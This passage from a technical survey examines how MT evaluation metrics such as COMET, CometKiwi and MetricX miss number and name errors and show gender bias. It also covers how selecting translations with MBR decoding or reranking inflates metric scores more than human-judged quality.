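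The overlap scores did better on this test. BLEU fell by 1.69 points for a changed number and 1.05 for a changed noun, and chrF++ fell by 1.32 and 1.41 respectively. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that a noun often has several valid translations, so many samples don't contain it and changing it lowers the score little. A number usually has only one or two correct forms, which plausibly makes word matching a decent check on it.

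### Is the metric at fault, or the pseudo-references?

COMET's developers trained it to compare translations with human references, but MBR decoding gives it samples that may contain errors. That mismatch could have caused the low sensitivity, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with the two human translations as references and an edited beam-search output as the candidate. The penalties grew to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. But the penalty for a changed number was still less than a fifth of the penalty for a changed noun, compared with about a sixth before, so flawed samples can't be the whole explanation.

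They also used the metrics to pick the sample closest to the human translations instead of the one closest to the other samples. For wmt20-comet-da, this barely changed the match on numbers, which went from 90.3 to 90.8 in German–English and from 89.1 to 88.8 in English–German. For wmt21-comet-mqm, the match rose from 82.4 to 91.4 and from 77.1 to 86.0. The two versions seem to have failed for partly different reasons, since the first was insensitive to numbers with either kind of reference. Much of the damage from the second appeared only when samples replaced human references, so a test with human references alone would have missed it.

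### An attempted repair

Wrong numbers may simply have been too rare in COMET's training data. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich retrained wmt20-comet-da on its original 640,000 or so rated translations plus about 61,000 synthetic examples. They made each synthetic example by taking a rated translation between German and English that contained a number or a name and applying one random edit. The edited copy received the original rating minus a fixed penalty of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a standard deviation of the ratings. Each penalty produced a separate metric. These are the average changes in score when they repeated the sensitivity test:

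| Edit | Original | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | −0.037 | −0.047 | −0.219 | −0.393 |
| Name | −0.068 | −0.069 | −0.198 | −0.343 |
| Noun | −0.232 | −0.219 | −0.279 | −0.337 |

With the largest penalty, changing a number lowered the score ten times as much as before and slightly more than changing a noun. But replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun, by 0.305 against 0.394 in German–English.

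The translations the decoder chose improved much less. Number matches rose from 90.3 to 92.7 in German–English but only from 89.1 to 90.2 in English–German. Name matches rose from 65.3 to 66.5 in German–English and from 54.2 to 60.5 in English–German. In English–German, the retrained metric still did worse than BLEU and chrF++ on both numbers and names. Adding more synthetic data didn't help, because the gain in sensitivity peaked when synthetic examples made up 10% of the data.

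Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-R, the language model inside COMET, represents different numbers in very similar ways, and that further training can't easily undo this. Results on the sensitivity test may also have improved much more than the output because the same procedure produced both the test edits and the training edits. The metric may have learned to recognise those edits better than it recognises wrong numbers in real samples.

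The experiment tested one repair method on one metric and one language pair, and Amrhein and Sennrich note that other methods might work better. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) reports that giving the metric quality tags on individual pieces of words as extra input worked better than adding synthetic training data. The comparison used DEMETR, a large collection of translations with planted errors.

### Why good average agreement can hide a rare error

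Developers usually judge a metric by its overall agreement with human ratings, but this measure can miss large changes in how the metric responds to particular errors. In the retraining experiment, the 0.8 penalty made the metric ten times as sensitive to numbers. Its correlation with human ratings of whole translation systems fell from 0.998 to 0.997 for German–English and from 0.972 to 0.963 for English–German. A developer who looked only at these correlations would have kept the original metric.

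Suppose that one translation in 1,000 of a set of medical leaflets gives the wrong dose. If we draw two translations at random, the chance that at least one of them has the error is

$$1 - 0.999^2 \approx 0.002,$$

or 0.2%. A metric that puts every one of these pairs in the wrong order therefore scores only 0.2 percentage points lower on pairwise agreement than a metric that gets them all right. That would be hard to notice when human raters themselves disagree about many pairs.

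The error comes up far more often during decoding. If one candidate in 1,000 has a wrong dose, and the decoder draws 100 independent candidates per leaflet, about 9.5% of pools contain at least one faulty candidate. If the score ignores doses, faulty candidates are chosen as often as any others, so one output in 1,000 has the wrong dose. A score that penalizes wrong doses enough would reject nearly all the faulty candidates. If those candidates happened to share a feature that the score rewards, such as smoother wording, up to 9.5% of outputs could have the wrong dose. The metric's average agreement with raters would be nearly the same in all three cases.

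Averages over a whole test set also hide errors that aren't rare. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) compared three approaches in a competition on translating names and other entities. Their COMET scores were similar, but Google's Gemini model translated the entities more accurately than the others. The organisers had anticipated this, and their final ranking combined COMET with a separate measure of how many entities were correct.

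Agreement about systems is also weak evidence of agreement on single texts, which is what a decoder needs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics across 16 language pairs. Metrics based on large language models were the best at identifying the better translation system, but on individual passages they did worse than older metrics that compare words, characters or word vectors with a human reference. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by this result and say it needs more analysis.

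### Do newer metrics still miss such errors?

Researchers usually look for the errors a metric misses with a challenge set, a collection of translations with known errors. Typically, each correct translation is paired with a faulty version, and researchers check which of the two the metric scores higher. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built a challenge set with 68 kinds of error, from altered characters to mistakes that take world knowledge to catch. They focused on accuracy errors because these can be dangerous in legal and medical texts. *ACES* (2023) tested 33 metrics on the set, and two that relied on large language models did poorly.

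Later versions of COMET are much better at catching plain number and name errors. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a version that also marks the errors it finds. Its developers inserted wrong numbers, wrong names and reversed negations into translations, and the metric marked most of them as major or critical. The median score fell by around 20 points. For *MetricX-24* (2024), Google's developers added synthetic training examples of errors that earlier versions had commonly missed. They also had to write new test examples, because DEMETR didn't cover several of these errors.

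Metrics still miss other errors. For *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues had three experts review machine translations of 150 difficult passages and identify the errors that would mislead a scholar. They then planted eight kinds of error in other translations, one at a time, and kept 1,031 pairs of original and edited translations in which the edit had worked as intended. Another 334 pairs contained harmless changes, such as different punctuation. The table shows some of the average changes in score, standardised for each metric; a higher figure means a larger penalty. All three metrics were given a human reference translation, and GEMBA prompts a GPT model for a rating.

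| Change to the translation | COMET-22 | MetricX-24 | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" instead of "he" | 0.04 | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| Subject left out | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Wrong tense | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Wrong title ("king" for "duke") | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Modern Chinese instead of English | 2.08 | −1.27 | 1.06 |
| *Harmless:* name added in Chinese | −0.49 | −0.31 | −0.73 |
| *Harmless:* sentences divided differently | −0.67 | −0.56 | −0.74 |

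Quinjica and colleagues conclude that no metric reliably detects a wrong tense or title, and they treat a negative standardised figure as a failure to penalise the error. That may be too harsh, because standardising normally subtracts the metric's average change, so a negative figure could mean only a smaller penalty than usual. Comparing errors with harmless changes avoids this problem. COMET-22 penalised a wrong title about as much as the harmless addition of a name in Chinese. MetricX-24 was the most sensitive metric overall, but it gave its smallest penalty to output in the wrong language. None of the metrics was trained on Classical Chinese, so they may do better on modern languages.

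Lavie and colleagues report that in the 2025 WMT tests, quality-estimation metrics including CometKiwi and MetricX often gave high scores to translations that started faithfully and then continued with fluent but irrelevant text. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared metrics with human ratings and found that the two usually agreed on reversed meanings and obvious hallucinations. But the metrics scored some translations with crucial information missing or mistranslated much higher than raters thought they should.

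A language model can also look for serious errors directly. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, asked several models whether a German translation of an English sentence contained a major error. They measured success with the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a data set built largely from planted errors, but only 0.33 on data from a 2021 WMT competition, or 0.42 with a vote over three runs. The best result on the WMT data was 0.51, from the smaller GPT-4o-mini after training on about 170,000 examples. Chopra and colleagues explain that the WMT errors are subtler changes of meaning. A detector that finds nearly all planted errors can evidently miss many real ones, though GPT-4o is an old model and current ones may do better.

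Locating errors is harder still. At WMT 2025, the best system's error marks scored an average of 13.5 out of 100 for overlap with human raters' marks, while a second group of raters scored 47.5. The human raters didn't agree very well with each other either, and for translations into Japanese the second group scored only 12.0.

All these studies scored or judged ready-made translations, so they don't show how often a decoder using a newer metric would select translations with these errors. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on errors in translated farm-machinery manuals, simple rules find wrong numbers and units with high precision. A decoder could use such rules to discard candidates before scoring them, without relying on the metric to catch wrong numbers, though the rules would have to treat "3 pm" and "15:00", for example, as equivalent. Rules are less useful for errors with no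 fixed form. *INVAR-Agri* also cites a test in which a strong quality-estimation metric missed antonyms and removed negations.

### What an audit has to contain

An audit should start with targeted edits, scored the same way the decoder scores its candidates. For MBR decoding, this means using samples as pseudo-references, since wmt21-comet-mqm looked much safer with human references than it was in decoding. The auditor should also include harmless rewordings, because a penalty for an error offers little protection if rewording alone changes the score more. The same procedure can test for gender bias by comparing masculine and feminine versions of a translation, or for toxicity by inserting an insult.

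The audit also needs people to rank the errors by severity, because a change in score is hard to interpret without knowing how large it should be. The raters should rank the errors without seeing the scores. In the experiment with COMET, they would presumably have ranked a wrong year as more serious than a typo in a noun, the reverse of the metric's order. Severity depends on how the text will be used, so the raters should know that use well. A general reader might hardly notice "king" in place of "duke", but the experts who worked with Quinjica and colleagues considered it a serious error.

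Planted edits cover only the errors that someone thought of, so the auditor must also read what the decoder selects. Amrhein and Sennrich discovered the problem with numbers by comparing the translations chosen with COMET and with chrF++. They also noticed reversed meanings and nonsensical German compound words, but didn't count them. An auditor who reads outputs at random would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one output in 1,000. It is more efficient to read the cases in which two very different scores choose different candidates, and to let a program check whatever has a fixed form, such as numbers. The auditor should read the outputs again after any repair, because retraining COMET raised its sensitivity to planted number errors tenfold but improved the chosen translations only slightly.

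Preferably, someone other than the metric's developers should write the tests, since developers tend to test for errors they have already trained against. In WMT's yearly challenge-set task, for example, one group of participants, the "breakers", writes difficult examples, the metrics' developers score them, and the breakers then analyse the scores.

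## Does gender bias in the score reach the translations it selects?

Translators from English often have to choose a gender that the source doesn't specify. For example, a Wikipedia sentence describes Tymoshenko as an economist and academic without indicating a gender. An Italian translation needs a masculine or feminine word for "academic", or a phrase that avoids both. If the masculine word gets a higher score, a program that selects translations by that score could produce more masculine translations than the model does on its own. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of gender bias in quality-estimation metrics.

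They tested 11 metrics: three versions of CometKiwi, two each of xCOMET and MetricX-23, and four general language models prompted for a rating from 0 to 100. All the translations were from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. Most of the tests used gender-contrastive pairs, which are two professional translations of the same sentence that differ only in their gendered words, so any difference in score must come from those words. The pairs came from MT-GenEval, which covers all eight languages with sentences from Wikipedia, and GATE, which covers three with sentences written by linguists. A third dataset, mGeNTE, adds gender-neutral translations into German, Italian and Spanish.

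### When the source leaves the gender open

If the source $s$ doesn't reveal the person's gender, the feminine translation $h_F$ and the masculine translation $h_M$ are equally correct. The first test divides one score by the other:

$$\frac{\mathrm{QE}(s, h_F)}{\mathrm{QE}(s, h_M)}$$

A fair metric gives 1, and a metric that scores masculine forms higher gives less than 1. Most metrics scored the masculine version significantly higher in most languages. For Tymoshenko, xCOMET-XL scored the masculine version higher even when given a preceding sentence that made her gender clear.

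*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six languages. For the 2022 version of CometKiwi, the ratio ranged from 0.978 in French to 0.994 in German. For the larger CometKiwi 23 XL, it ranged from 0.903 in French to 0.991 in German. Zaranis and colleagues also found that the preference for masculine forms grew with the size of the CometKiwi model.

MetricX-23 was generally closest to parity, and in German it showed no significant preference. Zaranis and colleagues suggest this is because its training data included human reference translations labelled as perfect. The metric may have learned to recognise professional translations, and both versions here are professional.

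Most metrics also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones. In the test by Jang and colleagues, CometKiwi 22 scored neutral versions about 3% lower. Part of this gap may be unrelated to gender, because avoiding a gendered word often requires more rewording than changing its ending.

### When the source settles the gender

If the source contains "her", for example, only the feminine translation is correct. The second test counts how often a metric fails to score the correct version higher, with ties counted as failures. Zaranis and colleagues then divide the error rate for sentences about women by the error rate for sentences about men:

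$$\Phi = \frac{\mathrm{ER}(\text{feminine sources})}{\mathrm{ER}(\text{masculine sources})}$$

A value of 2 means twice as many errors on sentences about women. The test used professional translations and, for the specialised metrics, Google Translate output that had the correct gender. The table shows averages over the eight languages.

| Metric | Errors, professional | Φ, professional | Errors, Google | Φ, Google |
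|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 13% | 1.34 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 9% | 1.62 |
| xCOMET-XL | 10% | 1.81 | 12% | 1.96 |
| MetricX-23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 14% | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 | – | – |

CometKiwi 23 XXL was the only metric that made fewer errors on sentences about women, and this exception disappeared with Google's translations.

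These ratios are not very reliable, because each is an average of eight ratios, one per language, and some of those rest on very few errors. For CometKiwi 22, the ratio was 2.5 in German and 0.68 in Hindi. When Jang and colleagues ran the same test, this metric chose correctly in 99.2% of German cases but only 55.3% of Hindi cases, so the German ratio must depend on a handful of errors. Hindi, where the metric did worse on sentences about men, would account for about half of its errors across the eight languages. Counting all errors together would therefore bring the ratio much closer to 1.

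The gap is harder to dismiss when the preceding sentence indicates the gender. The specialised metrics weren't trained to use preceding sentences, so Zaranis and colleagues put the preceding English sentence in front of both the source and the translation. xCOMET-XL then made errors on 11% of the sentences about men and 45% of those about women. GPT-4o, which received the preceding sentence in its prompt, made errors on 24% and 61%.

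They also tried translating the added sentence before putting it in front of the translation. For CometKiwi 22, errors on sentences about men fell from 32% to 10%, but errors on sentences about women rose from 25% to 28%. Overall accuracy improved, but the gap in error rates between men and women widened. The system that translated the added sentence may have caused some of this, for example by using masculine forms in it.

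### Metrics that look fair because they return ties

Mistral 7B did well on the first test, with an average ratio of 0.996, but it failed to prefer the correct gender in 74% of cases where the source made the gender clear. The prompted language models mostly gave scores of 85, 90, 95 or 100, so two translations that differed in one word often got the same score. In the test with a preceding sentence, Mistral 7B tied 85% of the pairs, Llama 3.1 70B 55%, Gemma 2 9B 50% and GPT-4o 38%.

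Mistral 7B's scores are therefore insensitive to gender rather than balanced. A decoder that used them would have to choose between tied translations by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first in the list. The output would then have roughly the same mix of genders as the candidates, and wrong genders would appear as often as the translation model produced them. A useful metric has to ignore gender when the source leaves it unspecified and respond to it when the source specifies it, so an audit needs to test both cases.

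### Where the preference comes from

Earlier studies found similar preferences in metrics for other kinds of text. In *BERTScore is Unfair*, Sun, He and colleagues (2022) tested metrics that compare a candidate with a reference. One reference said that a carpenter made a desk for a clerk "because the clerk needed a desk". One candidate replaced "the clerk" in that clause with "she", and the other replaced it with "he". The sentence doesn't give the clerk's gender, but BERTScore gave the version with "she" 70 points and the one with "he" 39. When the pronoun stood for a chief who tipped a housekeeper, BERTScore preferred "he".

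Over 396 such pairs, the average difference was between 7 and 21 points for five metrics based on language models, and below 1.3 for overlap scores such as BLEU. Overlap scores are presumably fairer here because neither pronoun appears in the reference, so both count as mismatches. The size of the gaps is hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues rescaled each metric so that the lowest score in the dataset became 0 and the highest became 100, which magnifies differences between nearly identical sentences. They also averaged absolute differences, so a metric that scored "she" higher half the time and "he" higher half the time would still get a high figure.

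In one case, Sun and colleagues could see how the preference arose. MoverScore, which matches words by their vectors, paired "she" with "nurse" in the reference but paired "he" with "the". The underlying language model, BERT, had evidently learned to associate nurses with women. They also found differences for race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) used tests of association between words and between sentences, and also found social biases in some model-based metrics. Qiu and others (2023) examined image-caption metrics, including CLIPScore, which is also based on a trained model.

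BLEURT was the most biased metric in the study by Sun and colleagues, who suspect that it picked up additional bias from the human ratings in its training data. They added small layers to the metric and trained them to give both versions of a sentence the same score. In a version of BLEURT built on a small BERT model, the gap fell from 30.0 to 10.5 points, and the correlation with human ratings of translations rose from 0.77 to 0.81. They didn't test whether the repaired metric would select different texts. Any improvement in the selected texts may be smaller, because the attempt to make COMET more sensitive to numbers improved its scoring of constructed pairs much more than it improved the selected translations.

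### The test of selection

Zaranis and colleagues tested selection using TowerInstruct-v0.2, a language model specialised for translation. They used it to translate gender-ambiguous English sentences into six languages. The model first produced one translation per sentence by greedy decoding. It then generated 50 samples per sentence, and they kept the one that CometKiwi 22 or CometKiwi 23 XXL scored highest.

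To measure the gender balance, they searched each output for words found only in the feminine or only in the masculine professional translation. They subtracted the masculine matches from the feminine ones, so a negative number means more masculine translations. They also scored every output with COMET-22 against both professional translations.

| How the translation was chosen | Feminine minus masculine matches | COMET-22, feminine reference | COMET-22, masculine reference |
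|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | −45.67 | 86.73 | 88.45 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 22 | −46.84 | 87.66 | 89.39 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL | −43.47 | 87.46 | 89.11 |

The translation model was strongly biased before any metric was involved. Compared with greedy decoding, CometKiwi 22 increased the imbalance by 2.6%, and CometKiwi 23 XXL reduced it by 4.8%. Zaranis and colleagues conclude that the first metric worsens the bias and the second reduces it, but they report no margin of error, so either difference could be due to chance.

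The order of the two metrics was also reversed between the tests. In the pairs where the source left the gender open, CometKiwi 23 XXL preferred masculine forms more strongly than CometKiwi 22, but the output it selected was less masculine. If the reversal isn't due to chance, a likely reason is that the ratio in the first test doesn't measure how large the preference is compared with other differences in score. Fifty samples differ in wording as well as gender, and the preference only decides which one is selected when the other differences are small.

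Suppose 15 of 50 equally good candidates are feminine and 35 are masculine, and their scores follow a normal distribution. If the metric is unbiased, a feminine candidate is selected 30% of the time. If the metric lowers every feminine score by a fifth of a standard deviation, this falls to about 21%. With 1,000 candidates in the same proportions, it falls to about 18%. A metric with a larger absolute bias could therefore do less harm if its scores were also more spread out.

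Averages over languages can hide further bias. *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) tested how systems translate first-person sentences about products. Even systems that looked balanced overall were biased in different ways for different kinds of product.

### Bias in the candidates and bias in the score

Greedy decoding is the wrong baseline for measuring what a metric adds, because the metric never chose between the greedy translation and something else. It chose among 50 samples. Let $D_{\text{pool}}$ be the difference in matches if the program picked one of those samples at random. The total change then has two parts:

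$$D_{\text{output}} - D_{\text{greedy}} = (D_{\text{pool}} - D_{\text{greedy}}) + (D_{\text{output}} - D_{\text{pool}})$$

The first part comes from sampling, and only the second comes from the score. Zaranis and colleagues don't report $D_{\text{pool}}$, so their experiment can't separate the two.

Samples are probably less masculine than greedy translations. If a model gives a masculine form 70% probability and a feminine form 30%, greedy decoding always chooses the masculine form, but sampling chooses it only 70% of the time. Müller and Sennrich saw a similar pattern with common words, which beam search overused and random samples didn't. If the difference for random samples were −40, for example, CometKiwi 22 would have added 6.84 to the masculine lead. CometKiwi 23 XXL would have added 3.47, even though it looks like an improvement on greedy decoding. The researchers could check this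 by counting the matches in samples they had already generated.

The score can also choose only among the sampled candidates, so if all 50 are masculine, the output will be masculine. When the model produces a feminine form 2% of the time, about 36% of pools of 50 contain no feminine candidate. The sampling method used in this test makes such pools more likely because it never draws a token with a probability below 0.02. If the model assigns a feminine ending a lower probability than that, the ending can't appear, however many samples the program draws. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues set this threshold at 0.005, which would allow more of the rare forms.

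If a reranking score favours neither gender, the selected translations have on average the same gender balance as the candidates, so reranking neither adds nor removes bias. To get equal numbers of feminine and masculine translations from a mostly masculine pool, a program would have to favour feminine candidates deliberately or generate more of them.

Even with a score that treats both genders alike, MBR decoding can exaggerate a gender imbalance in the samples, just as it overuses common words. When most samples are masculine, a masculine candidate matches more of the others. If 70% of the samples are masculine and they are otherwise identical, MBR decoding always picks the masculine form. Real samples differ in other ways too, which would weaken the effect. Zaranis and colleagues tested only reranking, so the small shifts they found don't show how much MBR decoding would change the balance.

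### Filtering training data

Developers also use quality-estimation metrics to decide which translations to keep as training data. Zaranis and colleagues applied CometKiwi 23 XXL to the English–Italian pairs whose source leaves the gender open. Filtering at a typical threshold of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones. If the two had been equally common before filtering, about 46% of the remaining translations would be feminine.

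The same metric seemed to improve the balance in the selection test. Both results can be true because a filter compares each translation with a fixed threshold instead of with other translations of the same sentence. If many translations score close to the 0.8 threshold, scoring feminine forms even slightly lower removes many feminine translations.

Filtering also makes the two sources of bias harder to tell apart. If developers train a translation model on the filtered data, the model can learn the metric's preference and later produce an imbalanced set of candidates.

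### FairQE

Jang and colleagues built FairQE to correct gender bias in an existing metric without retraining it. For each translation, the program goes through these steps:

1. A language model looks for words in the source that could lead to gendered words in the translation, and decides whether the source settles the gender. If it finds none, the program skips the next step.
2. A language model writes alternative versions of the translation, for example a masculine and a neutral version of a feminine one.
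3. The existing metric scores the original translation and the alternatives.
4. A language model gives the original its own score after comparing it with the alternatives and checking that any gender specified in the source is right.
5. The program combines the two scores and gives the language model more weight if the metric appears biased.

When the source leaves the gender open, the measure of bias $b_{\text{amb}}$ is the gap between the highest and lowest metric scores among the versions. When the source settles it, the measure $b_{\text{exp}}$ is the amount by which a version with the wrong gender outscores the right one. The final score is

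$$q_{\text{final}} = w\,q_{\text{LLM}} + (1-w)\,q_{\text{metric}}, \qquad w = \frac{B}{1+B}, \qquad B = 5\,b_{\text{amb}} + 5\,b_{\text{exp}}.$$

Suppose the source leaves the gender open, and the metric gives a masculine version 0.84, a feminine version 0.80 and a neutral version 0.78. The largest gap is 0.06, so $B$ is 0.30 and $w$ is 0.23. If the language model gives both gendered versions 0.85, their final scores are 0.842 and 0.812, which narrows the gap between them from 0.04 to about 0.03.

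FairQE brought CometKiwi 22's scores for feminine and masculine translations closer together in all six languages tested. The average ratio of feminine to masculine scores rose from 0.985 to 0.994, closing more than half of the gap. When the source made the gender clear, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi and from 95.0% to 97.3% in Arabic. Both metrics that Jang and colleagues corrected still scored neutral translations lower than gendered ones in all three languages tested.

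FairQE's correction didn't make the metric less accurate overall. On English–German translations with MQM ratings, it raised CometKiwi 22's average agreement with the raters from 0.743 to 0.812. A prompted language model, GEMBA-MQM, scored 0.830 on the same test but had a stronger preference for masculine forms.

On its own, the language model in FairQE isn't fairer than the metric. Its score alone gave an average ratio of 0.983, slightly worse than CometKiwi 22's. Combining the two presumably works because FairQE relies on the language model mainly for sentences where the metric's scores vary most with gender. Jang and colleagues warn that too much weight on the language model could push the scores past parity towards feminine forms.

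The FairQE paper describes its method as an "offline evaluation and analysis framework" and doesn't use it to select translations. With 50 candidates per sentence, it could require 200 or more calls to a language model. In the worked example, FairQE narrows the gap between the scores of the masculine and feminine versions, but the masculine version still scores higher, so a program choosing between those two would make the same choice as before. FairQE could change the outcome only when the candidates also differed in other ways.

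A simpler correction would be to give each candidate the average of the metric's scores for its feminine and masculine versions. When the source leaves the gender open, both versions would then get the same score. The score would no longer add bias, but the output would still reflect the imbalance among the candidates.

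## Does a higher score mean a better text?

A decoder that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates will nearly always raise the score, whether or not the texts get better. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) measured both the scores and the quality of the texts. They sampled 128 translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected from them using a wide range of metrics as utility functions. They scored the selected translations with the same metrics, and human raters marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework.

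Each reference-based metric gave its best score to the translations selected with it. MetricX, which predicts an error score (lower is better), gave greedy translations 1.58 and the translations selected with it 0.656, a difference of nearly one minor MQM error per segment. Human raters generally did not rate translations selected with a single metric better than greedy ones, and they rated some significantly worse.

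Kovacs and colleagues call this gap metric bias, meaning that selection raises the utility function's score more than it raises quality as people judge it. The optimizer's curse predicts such a gap for the metric used for selection, but the other neural metrics overrated the selected translations too. This is a bigger problem in practice because researchers often try to avoid the bias by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another.

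### Evaluating with a different metric

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference. It occurs when a metric, or a close relative of it, has influenced the texts it evaluates. The influence is direct if the metric chose the output, and indirect if it shaped the model, for example by filtering the training data. They sampled 20 translations per sentence from Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and compared several utility functions. These are some of the results for English–Chinese:

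| How the translation was chosen | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Selecting with COMET slightly lowered the BLEURT score and vice versa, but both methods improved the CometKiwi and MetricX scores. In the other three translation directions, selecting with COMET or BLEURT improved the scores on all the neural metrics. chrF fell by three to four points in the table, but that doesn't prove much either, because an overlap score also falls when a translation uses good but unexpected wording.

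Pombal and colleagues then looked at individual sentences. They first compared greedy translations from the 7-billion-parameter model with those from a version ten times as large, whose improvement didn't come from optimizing a metric. COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared the smaller model's greedy translations with its COMET-selected ones, that share fell to about 63%, and many sentences gained on COMET while losing on chrF. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in a similar way, though less strongly. Human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition showed the same kind of distortion in COMET.

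Language-model judges can have this problem too. When Pombal and colleagues used a judge called Prometheus 2 as the utility function for Chinese–English translation, the judge's average rating of the translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Interference can distort the rankings of a whole competition. At WMT 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR decoding with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs in the organisers' automatic ranking, but not according to human raters. The automatic ranking combined MetricX and CometKiwi, so leaving out COMET was not enough to prevent interference. The following year, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding, and said the official ranking, based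 on human evaluation, would replace it.

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate translations from four reranking systems on a scale from 1 to 5. With one exception, a learned metric agreed less with the human ratings once a system had optimised it, and it no longer ranked the systems reliably.

Interference can also affect research on how much sampling is worthwhile. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty about a sentence predicts how much the COMET score improves with more candidates. The correlation was 0.57 to 0.69 when COMET was also the utility function, but 0.35 to 0.43 for reranking with CometKiwi. The two decoding methods also differ in other ways, so interference may explain only part of the gap.

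### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It assumes that COMET has a normal relationship with other metrics, which selection disturbs:

1. Collect translations that no metric helped to select, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
3. Score the suspect system's translations with the other metrics, and use the prediction in place of the real COMET score.

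The inputs are also somewhat inflated, because selecting with COMET raises scores on related metrics. Using a varied set of metrics may reduce this distortion.

The correction, MintAdjust, was tested on pairs of systems from WMT 2024 in which one system was the COMET-selected Tower-v2. Agreement with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect, was 0.8278 with MintAdjust and 0.8277 with uncorrected COMET. For pairs of strong systems, it was 0.6846 with MintAdjust and 0.6775 with uncorrected COMET. These gains are very small. A version that learned from all the other systems' translations and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.8656, but it was the best of 18 versions on the same test data, so the optimizer's curse applies to that figure too.

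xCOMET scored 0.8199 and MetricX 0.8219 on all pairs, both slightly below COMET, even though COMET was used to select the translations under test.

### When people do prefer the selected text

An earlier experiment gave a much more favourable result. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) sampled 1,000 translations per sentence from an English–German model with 375 million parameters. They used several utility functions, including YiSi, which matches words by their vectors, and two versions of BLEURT. Professional translators then marked errors under MQM, and beam search scored 2.03 errors.

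| Utility function | Its own score for beam search | Its own score for MBR output | MQM errors in MBR output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 34.2 | 34.8 | 1.86 |
| chrF | 62.5 | 64.1 | 2.14 |
| YiSi | 85.3 | 86.0 | 2.45 |
| BLEURT 0.1 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 1.57 |
| BLEURT 0.2 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Decoding with each of the five utility functions raised the score on that function. Only the two versions of BLEURT produced significantly better translations than beam search, and the output chosen by chrF and YiSi had more errors. With BLEURT 0.2, major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7, but a human translation still had a much lower error score, at 0.39. In the opposite translation direction, BLEURT 0.2 reduced the error score only from beam search's 0.35 to 0.27, and the difference wasn't significant.

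Kovacs and colleagues think the contrast with their own result arises because a stronger model leaves less to gain. If most of Gemini's candidates are good, they differ little in quality, so the metric's errors make up a larger share of each winning margin, as in the earlier calculation of the optimizer's curse.

Selection can also fail because the model is too weak. When Freitag and colleagues used a smaller model with 93 million parameters, MBR decoding with BLEURT 0.2 raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 4.31 to 3.55. For the larger model, the ratings rose from 4.47 to 4.67. With a weak model, the pseudo-references are poor and the pool may contain few good candidates.

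Reranking did badly even with the larger model. Reranking with an early quality-estimation version of COMET raised the COMET score from 36.0 to 60.6, but the translators' rating fell from 4.47 to 4.05. With the next year's version, the rating fell to 3.44. Freitag and colleagues found serious errors in the output and some translations unrelated to the source. They note that MBR decoding would have penalised such outliers.

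Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a newer test of reranking, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They used CometKiwi to choose among translations from Qwen2.5, a family of language models. Four bilingual annotators rated English–Japanese translations of 50 segments for each model size on a scale from 0 to 100. The human reference translations scored 73.5.

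| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
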